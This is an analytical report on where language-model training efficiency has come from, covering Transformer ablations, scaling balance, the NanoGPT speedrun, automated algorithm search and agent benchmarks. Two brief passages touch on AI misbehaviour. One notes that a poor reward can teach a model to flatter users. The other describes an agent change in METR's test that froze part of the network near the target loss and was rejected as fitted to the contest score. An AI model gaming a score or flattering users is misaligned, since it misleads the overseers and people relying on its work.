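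### Taking a modern model apart

The team began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from parts that were standard by 2023. They swapped one part at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which is poor but was the lowest that every version could reach.

| Part | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
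| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Applied before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a simple curve applied to each layer's output | SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
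| Learning-rate schedule | Any of three common ones | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they improved it less than their separate gains predicted. The team built a "retro" Transformer that used older choices for all four parts other than the optimiser. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the team measured 1.33 times. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design, and measured a 7.9-fold gain where multiplication predicted 21.7.

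They explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't built for it. Comparing the two engines in a modern car would therefore overrate the modern one. Similarly, removing one part from a modern network may overstate that part's contribution, because the remaining parts work less well together without it.

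The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. The combined gain is 2.7 when it is also measured from individual runs, which is much closer to 3.55.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* worked in the opposite direction, adding newer parts to an old GPT-2-like network with about 50 million parameters. Three additions had separate gains of 1.84x, 1.87x and 1.06x, which multiply to 3.65x, while their combined gain was 3.48x. This fits the car explanation and suggests that small improvements can accumulate almost fully when developers add them to an existing model one after another.

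### Transformers against LSTMs

The gains at this small scale multiply to a factor of only about 76, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that the MIT team did not test. To see whether the rest of the gains appear in larger runs, the team trained series of models ranging from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs.

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer can use every earlier token directly, and during training it processes all the tokens in a passage at once. The team tried to give the LSTM a fair chance, for example by leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In one test, removing dropout lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. With the older recipe, which included dropout, the Transformer's advantage would have looked larger.

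They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted the rest to this formula, where *C* is training compute:

reducible loss = *A* × *C*^−α

| Model | *A* | α | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |

The Transformer's advantage grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

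The modern and retro Transformers have almost the same exponent, so six years of refinements lowered the curve without making it much steeper. Using AdamW instead of gradient descent also made little difference to the slope.

### The balance between parameters and data

The other scale-dependent innovation was the 2022 Chinchilla correction to earlier advice on how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that developers spend most of it on a larger network. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed them would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. A developer who followed the Chinchilla results would use roughly 3.2 times as much of each. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the 2020 models and to details of how the OpenAI team counted parameters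 and set the learning rate.

The MIT team put both recommendations into the Chinchilla formula and calculated how much compute the better balance saves. Their equation gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the better balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.9 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A developer who compared the two recommendations at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen no difference. The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

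### How two changes make up 88%

The team took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, their estimates multiply to a total gain of about 3,360:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7 from the better balance of parameters and data
- 2.6 from everything else, mainly the refinements in the first table and mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of the network's many sub-networks

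Since the factors multiply, their shares are based on logarithms, which add. The base-10 logarithms are 2.547, 0.568 and 0.415, which total 3.530. The first two make up (2.547 + 0.568) ÷ 3.530, or 88%, and the first, for the Transformer, makes up 72% alone.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or many small innovations could explain the gap, but so could errors in the extrapolation.

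The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the compute used to train the largest Transformer in the experiments, which was about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into very large errors in the total. When the team changed the difference between the LSTM's and Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, and held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

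The first part of the extrapolation has some independent support. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the best rival English-to-German translation system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the gain at 20 to 50 times, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* had put it at about 60. These figures are close enough to 77 to make the growth up to 2017 believable, although translation is a different task.

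No such check exists for the 2023 figure, because the MIT team found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the difference.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. If developers trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute, its efficiency would seem to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A rapid historical trend measured against an old design therefore doesn't imply that anyone is still finding better methods.

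### Which innovations depend on compute

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorted seven innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute to help. It used published results to estimate the gains from those that do: 20–50 for the Transformer, 7–11 for mixture of experts, and about 5–7 for sparse attention, in which each token uses information from only some of the earlier ones. The innovations that help at any scale had gains below 2.

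The estimate for mixture of experts is doubtful. The upper figure, 11, comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in much more than that one design choice. The MIT team reviewed comparisons with matched compute and settled on 2.

The researchers then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test some of the innovations directly:

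| Innovation | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, a faster kernel | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two innovations made the smaller model less efficient but did almost no harm in the larger one, as the team expected. The team labelled the first three "compute-independent", but the combined gain from those three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, little of the gain would be left in a large model.

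The table is also inconsistent. At the larger model size, sparse attention and multi-query attention both ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model. By the paper's definition, their gains should therefore be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96 and 0.93. In any case, two small model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, used the survey in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) to suggest that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Nearly all the compute-dependent innovations the researchers found were the Transformer or designs derived from it, so the figure depends largely on how much credit the Transformer deserves.

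### The human record on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Gundlach analysed, gives a more detailed history of refinement. Contestants train their models on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's page from early 2025, sets out the rules. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Because results vary from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target. They may not change the stream of training text, but almost everything else is allowed.

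METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the records with the help of an AI coding tool. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. (Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person.)

Most of the speed-up came from ideas that already existed. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas they invented. On a logarithmic scale, imports account for just over half of the speed-up and inventions for about a seventh. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, but a third of the later ones did.

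METR also rated how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas together contributed a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. In November 2024, for example, one contestant switched to a newly released library for attention, and the time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Adopting the library was simple, even though the library itself is sophisticated. These ratings are subjective, and the record leaves out every idea that failed.

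METR also cites two estimates of the total gain since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill's estimate, 707-fold, is a reduction in training time on fixed hardware, and it includes ways to do the same arithmetic faster, such as shorter number formats. Hans Gundlach's estimate, about 75-fold, is a reduction in cost. It probably comes from a comparison Gundlach made between the largest GPT-2, which cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy's $672 replication in 2024. Gundlach attributes about tenfold of that saving to cheaper hardware and threefold to using fewer FLOP.

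The two analysts' figures for FLOP alone are close, at 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a factor of roughly 27 to 41, far less than 707.

### Muon and re-tests of optimisers

The best-known invention from the speedrun is Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan, who started the contest, introduced with Jeremy Bernstein in October 2024. AdamW adjusts the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon instead treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and works on the whole grid:

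1. It averages the recent gradients, the directions in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, into a matrix *G*.
2. In mathematical terms, any such matrix is a product *U S V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* describe a set of independent directions and *S* says how strongly *G* points in each.
3. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *U V*ᵀ. This keeps the directions but makes them all about equally strong, so that a few dominant ones do not crowd out the rest.

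Calculating *U* and *V* exactly would be too slow, so Muon uses an approximation that takes five rounds of matrix multiplication and adds less than 2% to the training time. According to the contest page, a model learns about 1.5 times as much from each token with Muon as with Adam. In *modded nanogpt remixed*, a tuned baseline took 10 minutes 15 seconds to train with Adam and 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon, which is 1.7 times as fast.

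According to METR, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon. A contest on a tiny model can therefore produce a method that developers of large models use. But this does not show how much compute Muon saved them.

Such gains tend to be smaller when measured carefully. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) re-tested ten optimisers, some of which had been reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier comparisons had tuned the new optimiser more thoroughly than the old one. With equal tuning, the best methods, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites a 40% gain from Muon at every scale tested, so researchers do not yet agree on how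 large Muon's advantage is.

In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Jean Kaddour and colleagues re-tested several methods that were supposed to reduce the compute needed for training. The gains disappeared when they gave the ordinary method the same compute and let its learning rate decay fully. In 2020, Davis Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which removes unneeded weights from a network. The papers used so many different tests that the reviewers could not tell which methods worked best.

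Re-tests can also show that an old method is better than it seemed. Recent work found that a small batch size and the right settings close most of the gap between ordinary gradient descent and Adam for Transformers, although researchers had long thought gradient descent was much worse. The MIT team used those settings and still measured a gain of 1.67 for AdamW, which would have looked larger with worse settings for gradient descent.

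### Refinement or another large change

This history may mean that developers have nearly exhausted the refinements to the Transformer, that rare, large changes still lie ahead, or both.

Some experiments suggest that algorithmic improvements are running out. In the MIT team's small models, the refinements from 2017 to 2023 together raised efficiency less than threefold and barely changed the slope of the scaling curve. Optimisers with larger reported gains tend to lose much of their advantage when re-tested.

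The speedrun makes this less convincing. The baseline needed 10 billion tokens to reach the target loss, and by early 2025 contestants needed only 0.73 billion, still with a small Transformer. Most of the techniques they used were available by 2023, but nobody had combined and tuned them for this task. The record then stalled near 3 minutes, and one reader had thought the contest was saturated. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the stall lasted until July 2025, after which the record fell by another 20%.

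METR (2026) extended the record to April 2026, by which time the speed-up was 33-fold, and estimated how much work each gain had taken. Since the 19th record, no single change has cut the training time by more than 8%, but together the changes have cut it by 57%. Each 1% reduction took about 16 hours of work throughout, even as the training speed roughly doubled. Two contestants told METR that good ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to keep the work per gain from rising.

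The estimate is rough, since it relies on those two interviews and on an AI model's guesses about the rest. Before the 19th record, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of labour, and afterwards it cost about $2,500. The cost has been steady since then, but it could jump again.

It is also unclear how much of this progress would carry over to large models. Some of the methods probably won't, according to the contest's page. When Jordan scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 on one test for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving, compared with about 3.5-fold on the small model at the time. There therefore seems to be more room for refinement than the MIT results suggest, but less at the scale that matters to large developers than the speedrun's 33-fold gain implies.

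The case for large changes rests on two examples in eleven years, one of them the correction of a mistake, which are too few to estimate how often such changes occur. Gundlach thinks efficiency on tasks like the speedrun could still improve by several orders of magnitude, particularly if contestants could make larger changes to the architecture, but does not predict that it will. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that frontier laboratories often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x, though outsiders cannot check this.

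If large changes exist, an AI system would have to recognise them without a full-size training run for every candidate. Josephson thinks this makes them hard to find. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that even an experiment a leading laboratory calls small may use hundreds of advanced chips.

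The MIT experiments support Davidson's view on this point. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM looks modest at any single small size, but training models of several sizes shows that the advantage grows with size. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia released in 2017. However, the team already knew which design would win and had a well-tuned version of it to test. Someone with a new architecture would have to find good settings for it first, and a poor choice could hide how much faster it improves with size.

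## Automated search for learning rules, architectures and low-level code

People devised almost all the innovations described so far. Researchers have also written programs that search for better architectures, learning rules and kernels, and some have found designs that outperform the best human ones.

### The parts of a search program

A search program needs a space of candidates, a way to make new candidates from old ones, a score, and a rule for choosing which candidates to keep. Suppose an engineer wants a faster kernel for multiplying matrices. The kernel cuts the matrices into blocks, and the engineer allows 16 block heights and 16 block widths, which gives 256 candidates. The program times a few of them, changes the block height or width of the fastest, times the new kernel, and keeps it if it is faster.

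This search cannot find anything better than the best of its 256 candidates. A kernel that merges the multiplication with the next operation might be much faster, but the search space does not include it. A search scored only on speed may also choose a kernel that gives wrong answers, and one scored on a single type of chip may choose a kernel that is slow on another.

A wider search space contains better candidates but also far more useless ones. *OPTScientist* (2026), on a system for discovering optimisers, notes that searches through unrestricted code tend to produce invalid programs, while narrow searches find only variants of known methods. Its system searches within a small programming language that rules out malformed optimisers but still allows many different mechanisms.

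Search methods differ in how strongly a good score shows that the result is correct. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* frames the search as a game in which reaching the final position guarantees a correct method. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, a program earns points for speed and for sorting a set of test inputs correctly. Passing those tests is some evidence that the program will sort every input, but doesn't guarantee it.

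### Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program chooses the layout of a network. The earliest versions trained every candidate fully, which took thousands of chip-days. Later methods needed less compute but were much more complicated. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested whether the complexity was worthwhile.

One of their tasks was to predict the next word in a small standard collection of text. Each candidate was a cell with eight nodes, each of which applied one of four simple functions. If a node can take its input from any earlier node or from the cell's input, there are 8! × 4⁸ possible cells, or about 2.6 billion.

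Li and Talwalkar picked cells at random, trained them briefly and dropped the weak ones. On a text task, their best cell had a perplexity of 56.4, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56.4 equally likely words. The published figure for ENAS, a leading search method, was 56.3. On a standard set of tiny images, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. A newer method, DARTS, did better than this random search with about the same compute. But when Li and Talwalkar let all the candidates share one set of weights, so that scoring each one took much less compute, random search achieved the best result yet reported for an architecture search on the text task.

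Random search does well when good designs are common in the search space, so much of the credit for these results belongs to the people who chose that space. Researchers had published the Transformer two years earlier, but no search method could have found it among these 2.6 billion cells, because none of the four functions lets a token draw directly on every earlier one.

### AutoML-Zero and Lion

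*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed nearly all the expert-designed parts. Its candidates were whole learning algorithms built from 65 high-school-level mathematical operations. Each algorithm had three functions, which started empty: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers.

In each cycle, the program removed the oldest algorithm from a population of a few hundred, picked about ten others at random, and copied the best of them. It then changed the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction. Good algorithms for even a trivial task could be as rare as one in 10¹², so purely random search made too little progress. The evolutionary search nevertheless rediscovered a small neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error. On simple image tasks, it then found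 algorithms that beat such a network, using techniques such as averaging the weights over time. When training data were scarce, it found a technique similar to dropout.

People already knew these techniques, so AutoML-Zero shows that a search can find good learning algorithms with little help, but it does not show that better ones remain undiscovered. The search also depended on scoring each candidate with very little compute. At its top speed of 10,000 candidates per second on each of 1,000 processor cores, it would score about 4 trillion candidates in five days. If each candidate took one minute on one chip, 1,000 chips would score only about 7 million in the same time.

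*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a search, limited to optimisers, that produced Lion. Lion saves memory by keeping one running average for every weight, where Adam keeps two. It uses only the sign of a blend of that average and the latest gradient, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves up or down by the same amount at each step. People can read and analyse such a rule more easily than an optimiser that is itself a large neural network.

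Lion's developers had to deal with a large gap between the small tasks they used for the search and the tasks they cared about. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, still treats whether rules found on small tasks will work in full-scale training as an open question. Lion has not displaced AdamW as the standard optimiser, and some developers of large models have moved to Muon, which was designed by hand. The re-tests of other optimisers are also a reason for caution.

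### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. A learning rule determines how the agent changes after each experience. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had replaced the usual hand-written rule with a neural network and trained that network:

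1. They gave the rule network random weights, so at first it was a random learning rule.
2. A large population of agents learned with this rule, each in its own game. The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had fixed in advance, and the rule network determined how they learned from them.
3. The team calculated how small changes to the rule network would have improved the agents' performance, and adjusted it in that direction.
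4. After many rounds, they used the finished rule to train new agents in games that had played no part in the search.

Researchers used 57 Atari games to search for a learning rule, Disco57, and applied it directly to two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the search to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to find either rule. Across these benchmarks, the learned rules were better than or competitive with the best existing ones. The learned rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in the search.

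This gives stronger evidence than AutoML-Zero did that people have missed better learning rules, because the team compared its rules with the best hand-designed ones and included unfamiliar games. The rules also improved as the team added games and experience. But the search took a lot of compute, and the team had to build special software to run hundreds of agents in parallel.

People still decided what the rule network could take as input and what it could control, so the search could not have found a quite different way for an agent to learn. The search also moved in small steps, each chosen because it seemed to improve performance, so it could easily miss a change that helps only after several others are in place.

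Games also come with a score, whereas a developer who trains a language model to be helpful has to define the reward. A poor reward can teach the model to flatter its users, and a learning rule that is better at maximising the reward does not correct that mistake.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AutoML-Zero changed its programs blindly. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has language models propose the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats this loop:

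1. It takes a parent program from its database, along with other programs that scored well.
2. It puts them into a prompt, with their scores and any background that the engineer has provided.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits to the parent. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program on easy tests, then on harder ones if it passes.
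5. It stores the program with its scores. The database keeps a variety of programs, so that the search does not concentrate too early on one approach.

Language models can draw on techniques that have worked elsewhere, so they waste fewer attempts. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of proposals to improve functions of 10–20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and can improve programs of several hundred lines. Because it needs so few candidates, scoring each one can take as much as 100 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve also improved when it used better language models, whereas larger models had not helped FunSearch.

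On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this type of method was 49, which followed from Volker Strassen's work in 1969. For large matrices, applying the method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks lowers the exponent in the number of multiplications from 2.81 to 2.79. This saving is small, but anyone can check that the method works.

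The engineering results matter more for self-improvement, but they are the company's own measurements. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system produced these improvements:

- It sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used in Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.
- It found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. VentureBeat explains that the rule makes use of machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while still having processors free.
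- It sped up a version of the FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%.
- It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of the training time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

saving = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With a speedup of *s* = 1.23, the kernel's own running time falls by 18.7%. For Gemini's total training time to fall by 1%, the kernel's share of that time, *f*, must be about 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or 5.3%. Even if the kernel took no time, training would be only about 5.3% shorter.

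Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. If ordinary algorithmic progress is threefold a year, it yields a 1% saving about every three days. The 1% saving from AlphaEvolve is still worth having when training is expensive, and it took little effort to find. Google DeepMind reports that the system cuts the time needed to improve a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

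A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported wider use. Google now regularly used the system to design its AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up training and running models of molecular forces about fourfold. These gains are much larger than 1%, perhaps because specialists had spent less time on that code than on Gemini's. They suggest that a search could save a lot of compute at ordinary companies but add little at the laboratories with the best engineers.

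### Training the searcher on one problem

AlphaEvolve's language models learn from the search only through what appears in their prompts. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead continued to train a model on its own attempts at a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 rounds, it makes 512 attempts and then updates a small set of added weights. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

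Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a search needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore maximises this quantity, where *R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts and β controls how strongly the best attempts count:

*J* = ln E[e^(β*R*)]

Suppose one strategy always earns 5, while another earns 10 once in ten attempts and nothing otherwise. Their averages are 5 and 1, so ordinary training leads to the safe strategy. With β = 1, *J* is 5 for the safe strategy and about 7.7 for the risky one. TTT-Discover also starts many attempts from earlier solutions, favouring those that have led to the best results.

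The team tried TriMul, a kernel contest based on an operation in AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures. This table shows the running times in microseconds:

| Chip | Best human | TTT-Discover | Best of 25,600 attempts without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 9,220 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 5,390 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 3,255 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 4,902 |

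TTT-Discover beat the best human entry on every chip, although the search timed candidates only on the H100. The team reports an improvement of more than 15% on all four chips, but its B200 figures imply 12%. Without the extra training, the same model did far worse than the best human (last column).

On a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős, the method mattered less. The 25,600 attempts made without training beat AlphaEvolve's published answer, and TTT-Discover did better still. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open system similar to AlphaEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Some of AlphaEvolve's success therefore came from problems where several kinds of search could improve on earlier results, much as random search did well on network layouts.

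The contest's organisers reviewed the winning kernels and found that they used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better. The kernels merged more operations to avoid moving data and left the largest multiplications to existing libraries. They also stored some numbers in a less precise format. The rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical errors in a full workload, which the score did not measure.

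In another contest, for a kernel used to run DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry. The contest used AMD chips, but the team could not rent enough of them, so it timed candidate kernels on Nvidia chips during the search. The resulting kernels relied mainly on an automatic compiler and had little fine-grained tuning.

### When scoring is slow

Automated search can beat expert designs when a computer can score candidates accurately and with little compute. Kernels and some mathematical problems meet this condition, and games nearly do. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that require manual experiments are beyond AlphaEvolve's scope.

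Training methods for large language models are hard to search because a full-size test takes so much compute. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model takes about 6 million chip-hours if each chip runs at 27% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly 60,000 times the 100 compute-hours that AlphaEvolve can use per candidate. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, also expect pretraining to be relatively hard for AI systems to optimise, because feedback is slow. They regard the gains from AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover as real but expect such gains to shrink quickly once a system has found the improvements within its reach.

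A search for training methods therefore has to score candidates on small models, which can favour a candidate that is not the best for large ones. Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data, for example, would have shown no advantage in small enough runs. An engineer could score each candidate at several sizes, but each would then need several training runs, so the search could try fewer candidates.

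## Tests of AI agents on model-training code

An AI agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it edit code, start training runs, study the results and choose the next experiment, often for days without help. It controls more of the search than the language models in AlphaEvolve do. Several groups have tested agents on small training tasks that people had already worked on, which allows a comparison between agents and people.

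RE-Bench, a 2024 test, gave agents and human experts the same seven machine-learning engineering problems under the same time limits. According to METR's summary, the agents did better than the experts under short time limits and worse under long ones. PaperBench, from 2025, showed the same pattern. The models in both tests are long out of date, but the pattern matters for every later comparison because the winner can depend on how long the test runs.

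### METR's expenditure horizon

METR measures this pattern with an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a human improve a piece of code by the same amount. The agent outperforms the human only on smaller budgets. Suppose an agent makes a program 2% faster with its first $1,000 and then finds no further improvements, while a human needs $1,000 for every 1%. With $2,000, each makes the program 2% faster, so the agent's horizon is $2,000.

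In July 2026, METR estimated horizons for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each agent started from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March. It had continuous access to 32 H100 chips and could spend up to about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model. METR compared the agents with human contestants using its estimate that contestants put in about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement.

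Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the fastest will keep some that only seemed faster by chance. METR re-timed every apparent improvement more than 40 times, and the gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, a human with $10,000 would have achieved 4%.

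Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold used them wastefully. It doubts that a thriftier scaffold would have raised the final speed-up. The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

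METR's estimate of the human labor involved is probably too low, because it leaves out the work behind the papers that contestants borrowed from and much of the contestants' thinking time. In METR's interview notes, one contestant with 18 records mentions about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two interviewees reported for six records.

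METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, and those ideas produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the text-loading code, which the model arrived at by measuring how long each training step took. One rejected change froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest but is fitted too closely to that target. The agents mostly tried adjusting settings, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants.

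These agents worked alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. But METR considers agents' contributions to official speedrun records so far relatively shallow too. Cunningham and Shetty put two of these contributions at about 1.2% and 0.9%.

### Larger gains in other tests

Karpathy had reported a much bigger improvement in March 2026. In his autoresearch project, an agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for about five minutes on one H100, checks the loss and tries again. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. Together, those 20 reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, an average of 0.6% each.

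Karpathy had not found these changes when he tuned the code by hand, and he said they were real improvements whose gains added up. Most were small, such as new constants for AdamW. Some only changed the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. A new seed can improve a result by chance, so part of the 11% may be noise.

Intology, a company that builds research agents, got a much less favourable result when it tested Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch on *NanoGPT-Bench*. The agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, without internet access, to reproduce five months of human progress, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Intology found that they recovered only 9.3% of that progress and spent most of their compute on tuning settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but still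 tended not to implement them.

Prime Intellect, which supplies computing power for AI, ran the largest of these tests in the summer of 2026, with 153 runs across 18 models. The test used a different track of the speedrun, where the method that reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps wins. Contestants work on the optimiser, the training schedule and the network's starting weights. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access, and began from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, though the contest had not yet accepted it.

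Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run of each model, including these:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
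| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

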